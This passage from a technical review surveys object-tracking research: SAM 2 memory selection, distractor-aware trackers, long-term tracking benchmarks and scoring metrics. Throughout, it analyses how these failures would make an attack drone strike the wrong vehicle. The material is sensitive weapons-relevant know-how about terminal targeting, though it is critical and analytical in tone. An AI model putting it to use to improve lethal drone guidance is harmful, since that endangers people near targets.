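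The newest remedy checks each frame before it enters the memory. In *SENTRY*, Alansari, Michael and colleagues (2026) argue that selection by confidence alone is the main cause of drift in trackers based on SAM 2. Their module collects several candidate outlines and tracks each one backwards for ten frames, much as BackTrack does with templates. It then measures how well each backward path overlaps the target's recent path and stores the candidate that fits best. It also tracks neighbouring objects and uses their paths to rule out candidates that belong to them. If no candidate fits, it uses a prediction from the target's previous motion.

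Adding the module to the large version of SAM 2 raised the LaSOT score from 68.5 to 70.2, and the average gain over four benchmarks was 0.9 points. The gains are real but small for a remedy aimed at the dominant cause. Either the module catches only some of the bad frames, or much of the lost score comes from something else, such as loosely fitting boxes. The largest gain in this score was 13.8 points, for the small version of a tracker called SAMURAI on a benchmark with sudden changes and irregular motion, where SAMURAI's assumption of steady motion broke down. The large version gained 9 points on the same benchmark.

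### Correcting the track with a detector

A detector provides a different kind of check because it searches each frame afresh for a type of object, so errors from earlier frames don't carry over. *Detector-in-the-Loop Tracking* (2026) applies this to medical video of the glottis, the opening between the vocal cords. When the software detects drift, it wipes SAM 2's memory and rebuilds it from a corrected box. Otherwise, it only blends the new information into the memory.

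This suits a throat, which has only one glottis. A detector that recognises trucks will correct a track that has drifted onto a wall, but in a column of trucks it may move the track to the wrong truck.

*SDG-Track* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined a detector with a strict rule for updating templates. The system follows small drones with a camera on the ground and runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer from the same Nvidia family as the one investigators found in the Lancet. The detector needs about 150 milliseconds per full-resolution picture there, so it delivers only six or seven positions a second. Between detections, a faster program follows small patches of the drone from frame to frame. Each reliable detection resets the track and removes the drift accumulated since the last one.

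The faster program also keeps a template, but refreshes it only after the target's box has stayed stable for 50 consecutive frames, or about 1.4 seconds at the system's 35 frames a second. An occlusion that disturbs the box restarts the count, so the occluding object's pixels do not enter the template.

On a public set of drone videos, Wen and colleagues measured how often the track's centre was within 20 pixels of the true one:

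| Method | Share of frames within 20 pixels | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Large detector on every frame | 91.5% | 6.1 |
| Full SDG-Track | 88.9% | 35.1 |
| Constant-speed prediction between detections | 61.3% | 76.9 |
| KCF, restarted at every detection | 59.4% | 56.7 |

The poor result for KCF shows how quickly a simple tracker can lose a small, fast target, since it ran for only about 150 milliseconds before each restart. The table does not show what the 50-frame rule contributes, because Wen and colleagues tested their system by switching on whole modules. The module that contains the rule raised the share from 65.2% to 85.4%, but it also contains the frame-to-frame tracking, the smoothing and the removal of stray points. The 20-pixel limit is also generous. In one example the drone measures 12 by 10 pixels, so a track could be entirely off it and still count as correct.

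The rule also suits a distant drone better than one on an attack run. In the earlier dive example, a vehicle 67 metres away appears 2.7 times as wide 50 frames later. Depending on its threshold, a tracker with this rule might not update its template at all while the vehicle's appearance is changing most.

### The drift that remains

Most of these checks can still miss slow drift. SENTRY compares a candidate with the path of the last ten frames, which cover a third of a second at thirty frames a second. If the track has been drifting for longer than that, the recent path has drifted too, and a wrong candidate will match it. A stability rule has the same weakness, since a track resting on a patch of wall is stable. Comparison with the first frame avoids this problem, but it works only while the target still resembles that frame. In SENTRY's own examples, none of the trackers found a tiny target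 again after about 100 frames out of view.

The best checks also need computing power. SENTRY slowed the large version of SAM 2 from 44 to 33 frames a second on an A100, an Nvidia processor made for data centres. A cheap drone has much less computing power, so it may have to use a smaller model or an older, simpler rule.

The first frame is also a less reliable reference for a weapon that dives on its target than for a tracker in a benchmark test. Benchmark videos usually start with an accurate box or outline around a clearly visible object. With the wide-angle camera in the earlier example, an operator who designates a vehicle from 250 metres marks an object only 6 pixels wide. That image is the only one a person has confirmed, and it contains almost none of the detail needed to distinguish the vehicle from nearby objects.

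## Look-alike objects: the distractor-aware memory experiments

A sharp first image does not prevent every tracking error, because the vehicle beside the designated one may be another truck of the same model. A tracker that never drifts onto the background can still swap between the two trucks.

### Telling a truck from a tree and from another truck

*Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) traced this weakness to training. Developers had trained Siamese networks on pairs of patches from the same video, and most of each search area was plain background, such as road or grass. A network could do well on nearly all of these examples by separating objects from background, and very few required it to tell apart two objects of the same type.

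The effect is visible in the score map, which gives a match score for every position in the search area. In a video of athletes, an older network gave high scores to several people, including one in a white dress who was not the target. In another video the target left the frame, and a second network, SiamRPN, kept giving a high score because it was tracking something else.

Suppose the designated truck scores 0.90 and the truck beside it scores 0.87, so the tracker follows the designated one. If that truck turns slightly or a cloud dims it, its score may fall to 0.86, below the neighbour's. The tracker then centres its next search on the neighbour and, if it updates its template, starts storing images of the neighbour. Even after the truck turns back or the cloud passes, the track may well stay on the neighbour. The confidence score has dropped only from 0.90 to 0.87, too small a drop to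 alarm anyone.

Many trackers lower the score of positions far from the target's last position, which helps while similar objects stay apart. Zhu and colleagues warned that this is not guaranteed to work when the objects' motion is messy.

### Training against look-alikes

Their own tracker, DaSiamRPN, attacked the problem in two places. In training, they added pairs that show two different objects, some from different categories and some from the same one, and trained the network to score these as mismatches. During tracking, the software also kept a list of distractors, meaning objects that scored high but that it had not selected. It then chose the candidate *p* with the highest value of:

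match with template − ½ × average match with the listed distractors

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the designated truck matches the template at 0.86 and the listed distractors at 0.60. Subtracting half the distractor match gives it a score of 0.56. The neighbour matches the template at 0.87, but it is one of the listed distractors and matches them at 0.95, so its score is about 0.40. The truck would narrowly lose on template match alone, but the subtraction puts it clearly ahead.

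The rule depends on the tracker following the correct object when the software makes the list. After a swap, the designated truck is the high-scoring object that the tracker did not select, so the software adds it to the list, and the subtraction then pushes the track away from the truck.

Zhu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured each on 60 short videos and on 20 long videos filmed from drones:

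| Version | Score on short videos | Score on long drone videos |
|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN, the starting point | 0.344 | 45.4 |
| Plus still images of many more kinds of object | 0.368 | 47.2 |
| Plus mismatched pairs of objects | 0.389 | 48.6 |
| Plus subtraction of distractors | 0.411 | 49.8 |
| Plus a wider search after a loss | not tested | 61.7 |

Each change helped by about the same amount on the short videos. On the long ones, the wider search after a loss added 11.9 points, while the other three changes together added 4.4. Better separation of look-alikes helped there, but losing the target altogether lowered the score far more.

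### A memory for look-alikes

The distractor-aware memory of Videnović and colleagues needs no new training. It changes only which frames SAM 2 stores.

In each frame that SAM 2 stores, everything outside the target's outline counts as background, including any look-alike. A frame that shows both trucks, with only the target outlined, therefore gives SAM 2 an example of how they differ. SAM 2 normally discards such a frame once six newer ones have arrived.

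Videnović and colleagues split the memory in two. The *recent appearance memory* has three slots. One always holds the latest frame, and the others are updated only every fifth frame because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The *distractor-resolving memory* holds the first frame and up to three anchor frames, in which a look-alike was present and the target's outline was correct. SAM 2 normally marks stored frames with their age, but the anchor frames have no age mark, so an old one can count as much as a new one.

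The tracker then needs a sign that a look-alike is present. Videnović and colleagues found one in the two outlines that SAM 2 proposes for each frame but rejects. In the frames before a failure, the chosen outline was still on the target, but one of the rejected outlines already covered the distractor. Their software draws one box around the chosen outline and a second around that outline plus the largest piece of a rejected one. The boxes are almost the same size when the outlines agree, but the second is much larger when a rejected outline lies on a neighboring truck. For two trucks, each 40 pixels wide and 10 pixels apart, the first box is 40 pixels wide and the second is 90, so the ratio of the first box's area to the second's drops from 1 to 0.44.

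The software stores a frame with this sign only if four other conditions hold. The target must be in view, at least five frames must have passed since the last addition, SAM 2's estimate of its outline's accuracy must be high, and the outline's area must be close to its median over the previous ten frames. The last two conditions keep out frames in which the track may already be wrong.

### The distractor-rich test set

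Ordinary benchmarks contain many easy videos, which hide differences in how trackers handle look-alikes. Videnović and colleagues therefore built a harder set, DiDi ("distractor-distilled"), from the 808 test and validation videos of several well-known benchmarks. In every frame, a general-purpose image network marked the pixels whose features resembled the target's. A frame contained distractors, by their definition, if the number of these pixels outside the target was more than half the number inside it. The researchers kept the 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames met this test. These videos average about 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds.

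They ran SAM 2.1, an improved release of SAM 2, on DiDi with and without parts of the new memory. Robustness is the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target, and quality also accounts for how well the outline fits.

| Version of SAM 2.1 | Quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.649 | 0.887 |
| Stores no frames without a target | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| Also renews its memory only every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.914 |
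| Also keeps anchor frames whenever tracking looks reliable | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Keeps them whenever it detects a look-alike, reliable or not | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| Keeps them only when both conditions hold | 0.694 | 0.944 |

The full method cut the share of failed frames from 11.3% to 5.6%. Of the 0.045 improvement in quality, 0.018 came from storing fewer empty and repetitive frames, which has nothing to do with look-alikes. In the fifth row, detecting look-alikes without checking reliability gave lower quality than leaving SAM 2.1 unchanged. Videnović and colleagues explain that a bad outline of the target can also set off the look-alike sign, and storing that frame then amplifies the error.

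In one example, a zebra is partly hidden while other zebras stand nearby, and the tracker without the new memory moves to the wrong zebra. In another, a similar fish swims in front of the target and the track jumps to it. With the new memory, the tracker avoids both swaps. Even with it, the tracker loses a white rabbit against the snow of an avalanche after nearly half the sequence.

DiDi differs from a drone attack in two ways that favour the tracker. Every video starts from a hand-drawn outline, while a drone operator usually taps the target or marks a rectangle. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures showing that SAM 2 averages 79.3 points over 17 video collections when it starts from an outline and 74.4 when it starts from a box. The DiDi scores also come from powerful computers. On EdgeTAM, a version of SAM 2 for phones, the new memory raised robustness on DiDi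 only from 0.821 to 0.858, so about one frame in seven still failed.

### Stronger networks and smaller gains

Čížek and colleagues reran the distractor-aware memory on DiDi. With SAM 2.1, it raised the score by 3.7 points out of 100, slightly less than the original 4.5. With the newer SAM 3, it raised the score by only 0.4 points, from 71.4 to 71.8.

The newer network therefore seems to do by itself much of what the special memory did for the older one. The tests on SAM 3 also included four other hand-written rules and a controller that learned by trial and error which frames to discard. All of these versions scored between 70.8 and 72.0. This narrow range could mean that choosing frames better has little left to offer on this test, or that quality is no longer a sensitive measure of swaps, because a loosely fitting outline lowers it too. In the SAM 2.1 results, outline accuracy was 0.727,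 which would have kept quality near 0.73 even with no failed frames.

The results from the learned controller, which scored highest, also suggest that confidence may be a poor guide to which frames to store. The controller stored nearly all frames with middling confidence, but rejected the most confident frames about as often as those in which the target seemed absent. It stored many more frames when the target was moving or changing, which suggests that a confident frame often repeats what the memory already holds.

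### Drones that follow other drones

Tracking one drone from a camera on another is harder, since both move and the target may be only a few pixels wide. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking*, gave their tracker a written description of the target as well as its picture. The description influences which observations enter the tracker's memory and how long they stay there.

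On videos with similar distractors, the tracker scored 41.3 out of 100 for overlap with the true box, and the next best tracker scored 38.3. This was its largest gain among six kinds of difficulty. Qiao and colleagues still list similar distractors as a remaining cause of failure, because several drones, or background structures that resemble drones, can produce responses comparable to the target's. This occasionally leads to "incorrect but visually plausible localization".

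A description such as "small grey quadcopter" can help to rule out a mast or a bird, but it fits a second grey quadcopter equally well. An operator who looked away during the swap would look back to see a box around a drone, and might not notice that it was a different drone.

### What motion prediction adds

When two objects look the same, a tracker can still tell them apart by their position and motion. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) isolates this ability with two test sets, one of real videos with several objects of the same category and one with identical objects. The first set leaves out static videos, where a tracker could succeed without using motion.

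A common method is the Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position, size and rate of change, and predicts its box in the next frame. Yang, Huang and colleagues added one to SAM 2 in *SAMURAI* (2024), after observing that SAM 2 tends to favour resemblance over position in crowded scenes. Their tracker picks the outline with the highest value of:

α × overlap with the predicted box + (1 − α) × SAM 2's own score

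The weight α sets how much the prediction counts. In the two-truck example, the cloud reduced the designated truck's score to 0.86 and left its neighbour's at 0.87. If the designated truck overlaps its predicted box by 0.8 and the neighbour does not overlap it at all, equal weights give the designated truck 0.83 and the neighbour 0.44, so the prediction prevents the swap. On DiDi, SAMURAI reached a quality of 0.680, higher than the unchanged SAM 2.1 but lower than the distractor-aware memory.

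The prediction assumes that motion continues much as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Kalman filters often fail when motion is intense or abrupt. Every turn of a drone also shifts its camera's whole picture. With the wide-angle camera of the earlier example, the centres of two trucks 100 metres away with a three-metre gap are about 26 pixels apart, and a turn of 4.6 degrees moves the picture by the same amount. If smoke hides both trucks for half a second while the drone starts turning at 9 degrees a second, the predicted box can land on the wrong truck.

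Some trackers correct for camera movement before predicting, but the problem persists. *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) describes Kalman-based methods as limited when the camera moves a lot. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a benchmark of drone videos, says that keeping identities under severe camera motion remains unsolved.

### When two vehicles cross

Motion prediction is hardest when look-alike objects meet. Suppose two identical trucks drive towards each other and disappear behind the same building, with the designated one coming from the west. A few seconds later, one truck comes out on each side. The designated truck is now in the east if the trucks passed each other, or in the west if both turned back. A tracker that assumes steady motion will choose the eastern truck and be right only if they passed. More computing power would not help, because the video is the same in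 both cases.

Trackers can also confuse other kinds of moving objects when they come close together. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) tracks drones with a laser scanner, which records their positions but almost nothing about their appearance. It compares a method that commits to one match for each drone with a method that weighs several possible matches. In a scenario where drones occasionally came close together, the first method confused identities once and the second never did. Neither method confused any when the drones stayed more than 5 metres apart. *TrackFish3D* (2026) tracks identical-looking fish by predicting each fish's position from its recent velocity. The longer a fish goes unseen, the farther from the predicted position the software will accept a match. A fish that turns while hidden could therefore lose its identity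 to a neighbour nearer that position.

Combining motion with appearance helps if the vehicles look different. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) compares six trackers on two drone videos, each showing three vehicles passing under a bridge. OC-SORT, which uses only motion and overlap, kept all three identities in the first video and changed all three in the second. The new method, which also stores each vehicle's appearance, kept all six. Six vehicles are a small sample, and two vehicles of the same model and color would have removed most of the advantage.

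Small risks add up over repeated crossings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a track has a 5% chance of swapping each time another vehicle crosses the designated one. The chance of at least one swap in ten crossings is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

| Chance of a swap per crossing | After 5 crossings | After 10 crossings | After 20 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
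| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Even parked trucks can pass in front of one another in the picture as a drone flies past them. To keep the total risk over ten crossings at 5%, the risk at each crossing would have to be about 0.5%.

The 40% is the chance of at least one swap, which is not quite the chance that the weapon hits the wrong truck. With only two trucks, a second swap puts the track back on the right one, so the chance of ending on the wrong one is about 33%. In a column, a second swap may move the track to a third truck instead.

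The calculation also treats every crossing as equally risky and independent of the others, but the risk is likely to be higher where vehicles look most alike. If one attack in five involves near-identical trucks with a 25% chance of a swap at each crossing, and the other four carry no risk, the average is still 5% per crossing. The chance of at least one swap over ten crossings then falls to 19% across all attacks, but is 94% in the attacks with near-identical trucks.

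## Targets that disappear and return: long-term tracking tests

When the designated truck drives into a tunnel, the tracker has to detect that it is gone, stop reporting a position and search a larger part of the picture. When a truck appears, the tracker has to determine whether it is the same one. An error in detecting the loss or in identifying the truck can put the lock on the wrong vehicle.

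For years the standard tests gave developers little reason to work on targets that disappear and return. *Long-term Tracking in the Wild* notes that earlier benchmarks never labelled the target as absent. In the few frames where an obstacle hid the target completely, the popular benchmark OTB-100 placed the correct box over the obstacle, so a tracker earned points for following the obstacle.

In 2018 two research groups published tests of *long-term tracking*, in which the correct answer can be that the target is absent. *Now you see me* (Lukežič, Čehovin Zajc and colleagues, 2018) found that performance depended on how often the target disappeared and not directly on how long the video lasted.

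### When to give up and where to look

The usual search near the last position keeps distant look-alikes out of the comparison, and the confidence score usually controls the switch to a wider one. For *Long-term Tracking in the Wild*, the researchers added a simple switch of this kind to SiamFC, an early Siamese tracker:

- If the best score in the search area falls below a threshold, the tracker reports the target as absent.
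- In each new frame, it then searches one area at a random location.
- When a score rises above the threshold again, it reports the target as present and resumes normal tracking from there.

The threshold controls both when the tracker declares the target lost and what it accepts as the returning target. In a made-up example, the designated truck scores 0.9 in the open and 0.6 when a tree covers half of it, while another truck of the same model scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the tracker keeps following the half-covered target, but after a loss it will also accept the other truck. With a threshold of 0.85, it rejects the other truck but loses the target whenever a tree covers half of it.

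Trackers also widen their search in different ways. FCLT, a tracker from 2017, starts from the last known position and enlarges the search area the longer its confidence stays low. *GlobalTrack* (2019) describes a tracker that searches the whole picture in every frame and reports the target absent when the best score is too low. On 50 videos averaging 13,529 frames, or about seven and a half minutes at thirty frames a second, its box overlapped the true one by at least half in a larger share of frames than any other tracker's, by about 11 percentage points. The drawback is that a look-alike at the far edge of the picture competes with the target in every frame.

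### Precision, recall and the F-score

A test that includes absence needs a score that rewards a tracker for reporting nothing at the right time. Lukežič and colleagues built theirs on overlap, which is the area that the tracker's box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two boxes cover together. It is 0 if either box is missing. For a confidence threshold τ, the tracker counts as reporting a position only in frames where its confidence is at least τ. Then:

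Precision(τ) = sum of overlaps / number of frames in which the tracker reports a position

Recall(τ) = sum of overlaps / number of frames in which the target is visible

F(τ) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A made-up video of 100 frames shows how the scores work. The target is visible for 30 frames, hidden for 40 and visible again for 30. Whenever a tracker is on the target, its overlap is 0.8.

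| What the tracker does | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports absence, then finds the target again | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never reports absence, but is on the target whenever it is visible | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reports absence and never finds the target again | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Reports absence, then locks onto another object when the target returns | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

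The wrong re-lock has a lower F-score than the permanent loss, which is the right order for a weapon. But the gap is only 0.13, which is small given that striking the wrong vehicle is far worse than losing a track.

The final score is the highest F-score that a tracker reaches at any threshold. This makes the comparison between trackers fair, but it overstates how well they would all perform in use, because researchers can find the best threshold only after the test. Software on a drone has to use a threshold chosen before the flight.

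### The 2018 results

Lukežič and colleagues collected 35 videos with 433 disappearances, averaging about 41 frames, and ran 15 trackers on them. FCLT came first with an F-score of 0.48. The same five researchers had developed FCLT, but they published the videos and scoring software so that others could check the ranking.

MDNet, SiamFC and ECO, which never search the whole picture, took the next three places. *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking*, the group's extended study, examined why these trackers ranked so high. MDNet and SiamFC search no farther than other short-term trackers, but MDNet updates its stored appearance only when tracking seems reliable, and SiamFC never updates it. As a result, neither learns to follow an obstacle that hides the target, and both can pick up the target again if it returns close to where they are searching. The best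 F-score in the extended study, which used 50 videos, was only 0.41.

A separate experiment tested the search by itself. For each video, the researchers placed the first frame in the top-left corner of a blank picture three times as wide and high. After five identical frames, they removed everything except the target and moved it to the bottom-right corner. The target's appearance did not change, and the picture contained nothing else to confuse it with.

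| Tracker | Videos in which it found the target again (of 35) | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|
| FCLT | 35 | 79 |
| MUSTER | 29 | 0 |
| CMT | 28 | 1 |
| TLD | 17 | 0 |
| PTAV | 1 | 35 |
| LCT and nine short-term trackers | 0 | – |

Lukežič and colleagues read the source code of PTAV and LCT, which had been presented as long-term trackers, and found that both search only a small area around the last position.

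FCLT's 79-frame delay comes from its slowly growing search area. At thirty frames a second, the delay lasts 2.6 seconds, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 66 metres in that time. MUSTER, CMT and TLD respond at once because they treat every part of the picture as equally likely to contain the target. According to the extended study, searching the whole picture makes a jump to another object more likely, even a distant one, and FCLT's gradual search reduces such errors.

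Re-detection can also harm tracking when the target never leaves view. The researchers took eleven videos in which the target stays visible and played them forwards and backwards five times to reach an average length of 27,485 frames. FCLT and PTAV were among the trackers whose scores fell most, partly because their detectors sometimes activated while the target was still in view and moved the track off it. In a cycling video, PTAV jumped to another bicyclist. Its detector allows for changes in the target's appearance, so it also accepted a similar person nearby.

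Stronger networks did not remove the problem. *Flow Guided Short-term Trackers with Cascade Detection for Long-term Tracking* (2019) reports the best F-score in its comparison, 0.54, but lower precision than another tracker. The paper attributes this to wrong detections, which also disrupt the tracking that follows.

### OxUvA: scoring correct reports of absence

*Long-term Tracking in the Wild* introduced the other 2018 test, called OxUvA. It has 366 targets in 14 hours of YouTube video. The target disappears at least once in about half of the tracks, but only 4% of the labels say "absent". A tracker that never reported an absence could therefore be right about the target's presence 96% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers scored the two cases separately:

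True positive rate (TPR) = share of frames with the target present in which the tracker reports it in the right place

True negative rate (TNR) = share of frames with the target absent in which the tracker reports it as absent

Geometric mean = √(TPR × TNR)

A reported location counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. A tracker that never reports the target absent has a true negative rate (TNR) of 0, so its geometric mean is also 0, however well it follows the target.

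Most trackers of the time would have scored 0, which would have made the comparison useless. The researchers therefore allowed for randomly changing a share *p* of the "present" reports to "absent", and used the value of *p* that gives the best result:

MaxGM = maximum over *p* of √[(1 − *p*) TPR × ((1 − *p*) TNR + *p*)]

For a tracker that never reports the target absent, the best *p* is one half, and the score is half the square root of its TPR. Such a tracker cannot score above 0.5, even if it locates the target perfectly in every frame where the target is visible.

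MDNet, TLD and SiamFC with the random search did best among the trackers tested. Most of SiamFC's gain came from reporting when the target was absent, and the random search added little. The researchers found that plain SiamFC did almost as well when they relabelled its low-scoring frames as absent.

They also counted how many other objects of the target's type appeared in each video. With two such objects, only two trackers, EBT and LCT, did clearly worse. They suggest that these trackers may have locked onto distractors while searching the full image. Lukežič and colleagues read LCT's source code and found that it does not search the full image, so this explanation could be true of EBT but not of LCT.

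OxUvA has labels for only one frame per second. Its creators argue that a failure shorter than a second would be fairly harmless in many applications. Such a failure would matter in the last second of a dive, when a drone covers its final 25 metres.

*'Skimming-Perusal' Tracking* (2019) reports that all the deep-learning long-term trackers in its OxUvA comparison beat the older TLD, LCT and EBT. By 2023 the benchmark no longer had official scoring, because the correct answers for the test videos are secret and nobody maintained the competition server that held them, according to *Unsupervised Green Object Tracker (GOT) without Offline Pre-training* (2023). That paper therefore evaluates its tracker against the output of another tracker.

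### One re-lock in three

None of these scores directly gives the chance that a new lock is on the wrong object. A calculation shows what that chance depends on. Suppose a tracker has lost a truck in smoke, and there is a 50% chance that the truck is back in view. If it is, the re-detector finds it 90% of the time and ranks it above any other match. Five similar vehicles are also in view, and each independently triggers a false match 10% of the time.

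- Re-lock on the right truck: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- At least one false match among the five: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41
- Re-lock on a wrong vehicle: (1 − 0.45) × 0.41 ≈ 0.225
- No re-lock: 1 − 0.45 − 0.225 ≈ 0.325

The tracker re-locks in 67.5% of cases and locks onto the wrong vehicle in 22.5%, so one re-lock in three is wrong. This is the result even though the detector finds its target nine times in ten and wrongly accepts any given look-alike only one time in ten. The one-in-three figure also assumes that the detector always ranks the right truck first. If it picked at random among the matches, 48% of re-locks would be wrong.

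The result depends heavily on the scene:

| Chance that the target is back in view | Wrong re-locks with 1 similar vehicle | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 81% | 87% |

A stricter threshold lowers the share of wrong re-locks but makes the tracker miss more targets. If it cuts the detection rate from 90% to 70% and the false-match rate from 10% to 2%, only 15% of re-locks are wrong, but the tracker finds nothing in 59% of cases.

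If the truck has not returned, repeating the search raises the risk of locking onto a wrong vehicle. After a search finds nothing, the chance that the truck is in view falls from 50% to 9%. If the scene does not change and each search is independent, a tracker that keeps searching until something matches ends up on a wrong vehicle 52% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, because a vehicle that does not match in one frame will probably not match in the next, so the risk would rise more slowly. It still grows with each search, which bears on whether a weapon should search again at all.

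### The VOT and VOTS challenges

Researchers have run the VOT (Visual Object Tracking) challenge, the best-known regular comparison of trackers, every year since 2013. The 2018 edition included a long-term contest scored with Lukežič and colleagues' precision, recall and F-score measures, according to *CDTB* (2019). In 2023 the organisers merged short-term and long-term tracking into one contest, VOTS, in which trackers output outlines instead of boxes.

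A tracker receives the outline of every target in the first frame. In each later frame, the rules now require it to either outline each target or report it as not present. Sliding onto the background and jumping to another target both count as failures. *The Second Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2024 Challenge Results*, by Kristan, Matas and colleagues, describes a set of 144 videos with 341 targets, 168 of which leave the picture and return at least once. The median absence is 18 frames, which is 0.6 seconds at thirty frames a second, or 15 metres of flight at 25 metres a second.

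The 2023 and 2024 contests used the same videos, so their scores are comparable. The table sets the runner-up of 2023, HQTrack, whose scores come from *Tracking Anything in High Quality* (2023), beside the winner of 2024, S3_Track:

| Measure | HQTrack, 2023 | S3_Track, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.615 | 0.722 |
| Target visible: tracked successfully | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| Target visible: wrongly reported as absent | 15.5% | 7.0% |
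| Target visible: track drifted off it | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Target absent: correctly reported as absent | 69.4% | 78% |

Comparing a runner-up with a winner exaggerates the progress. S3_Track's quality in 2024 was 10% higher than the second-best entry's, which puts that entry at about 0.65.

The last row matters most for wrong-object strikes. In about 22% of the frames where the target was absent, the 2024 winner still wrongly outlined something. The score does not distinguish between passing look-alikes and patches of background. When the target was visible, the winner mostly failed by reporting that it was absent. These errors are less dangerous, provided that the weapon does not then lock onto something else.

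Separate detectors have largely disappeared since 2018. All 18 entries in 2024 used the same network to follow a target and to find it again. Developers classed 14 of the entries as short-term trackers, and only three entries had an explicit step for detecting failure and searching again. Half the targets in the contest leave and return, so the developers' decision to enter short-term trackers suggests that a strong network can recover from many short absences without such a step.

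The 2024 contest closed in June, a month before Meta released SAM 2, so its scores probably understate what the best trackers can now do. In *Visual object tracking and segmentation challenge workshop*, a summary of the next edition, Kristan, Matas and colleagues describe video segmentation models, which include SAM 2, as a promising direction for tracking in general. That edition drew 32 submissions and added a real-time contest in which delay affects the score (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025, *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results*). This brings the test closer to a drone's situation, because searching the whole picture can take much longer than ordinary tracking.

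The VOT Challenge organisers announced on their website a refreshed set of videos for 2026, with harder sequences, and a new contest in which a description identifies the target. They planned to name the winners on 13 July 2026. Because the videos have changed, a lower score in 2026 than in 2024 would not mean that trackers had become worse.

### A second viewpoint

All these trackers use one camera, and once an obstacle hides the target, they can only wait for it to reappear or estimate where it is. A second camera elsewhere may still have the target in view. *VL-UniTrack* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera on a drone with one on the ground. The test marks the target in both pictures at the start. In each new frame, the software cuts out the area around the target in each picture, stacks the two cut-outs and passes them through one network, which predicts a separate box for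 each camera. Short phrases such as "aerial view" and "street level view" help the network process the two pictures differently.

The researchers tested VL-UniTrack on more than 200 pairs of synchronised videos and compared it with other recent trackers, three of which also used several views. The score is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. In videos where something fully hides the target, VL-UniTrack scored 76.8% and the best rival 71.3%. In videos where the target leaves the picture, the scores were 95.7% and 88.8%. Both results support the idea that one view can carry the track while the target is missing from the other. But the score covers only position and gives no credit for correctly reporting that the target is absent, so the results don't show how often VL-UniTrack would follow something else during an absence.

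One of the paper's side experiments gives further reason for caution about confidence scores. During training, the software uses the view with the higher peak score to train the other. Xu and colleagues found that the higher-scoring view was the more accurate one in 66% of cases, and in 74% when the two views differed clearly in accuracy. Peak score was the best of the three confidence measures they compared.

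An attack drone would also need a link to the second camera, and jamming may cut that link during the final approach. Someone would have to mark the same truck in both pictures. If the scout drone's operator and the pilot marked different trucks, the software would combine views of two different trucks.

Xu and colleagues show that the track drifts when both views fail together, for example when the target is tiny in one picture and hidden or out of frame in the other. The track returns to the target once either camera sees it clearly again. They call this drift temporary, but a drone on its final approach may hit something before the track recovers.

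## Counting wrong-object tracks: benchmark scores and tests on drones

A weapon hits whatever the track is on at the end of the flight, but most benchmark scores are averages over a whole video. Suppose a tracker follows the designated truck for the first 57 seconds of a 60-second clip, then swaps to an identical truck beside it. The tracker is right in 95% of frames. If the clip came from a drone flying at 25 metres a second and ended at impact, the swap happened 75 metres out and the drone hit the wrong truck.

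### Overlap, success curves and restarts

Most single-object benchmarks base their scores on the overlap between the tracker's box and the true box. A *success curve* plots the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds a threshold, as that threshold goes from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the average overlap over all frames.

If the tracker in the example has an overlap of 0.8 whenever it is on the designated truck, its area is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Another tracker draws a looser box, with an overlap of 0.7, but never leaves the designated truck, so its area is 0.70. The benchmark would rank the first tracker higher, even though it ends on the wrong truck.

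The survey *Single Object Tracking* (2022) describes two ways to count failures instead. *Tracking length* is the number of frames from the start to the first failure, so it ignores the rest of the video. The *failure rate* is the number of times an operator has to put the tracker back on the target after it fails.

The VOT challenges long used restarts of this kind, and *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers* (2015) justifies them with a thought experiment. Each video has one hard moment, at a fraction α of its length, where the tracker fails with probability *p* and stays off the target until the end. If its average overlap is A while it is tracking and 0 afterwards, the expected score without restarts is:

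A × [1 − *p* (1 − α)]

With A = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, the same tracker scores 0.44 if the hard moment comes a tenth of the way through the video and 0.76 if it comes nine tenths of the way through. A late failure barely lowers the score, although for a weapon it leaves the least time for a correction. With restarts, the overlap is 0.8 in both cases, and the benchmark separately reports an average of 0.5 failures per video. In the older VOT contests, *robustness* meant this failure count, but in the DiDi tests it means the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target.

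*Visual object tracking performance measures revisited* (2015) also measures how failures are spread through a video, using a fragmentation indicator that is low when they cluster around one event and high when they are spread evenly. In videos of a bicycle and a sprinter, one tracker's failures clustered, probably because of confusing colours or a small target. Another failed almost evenly throughout, which suggests a fault in the tracker itself. A developer can warn operators about the first kind of weakness, for example by telling them not to use the lock in certain scenes.

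### Identity switches, IDF1 and HOTA

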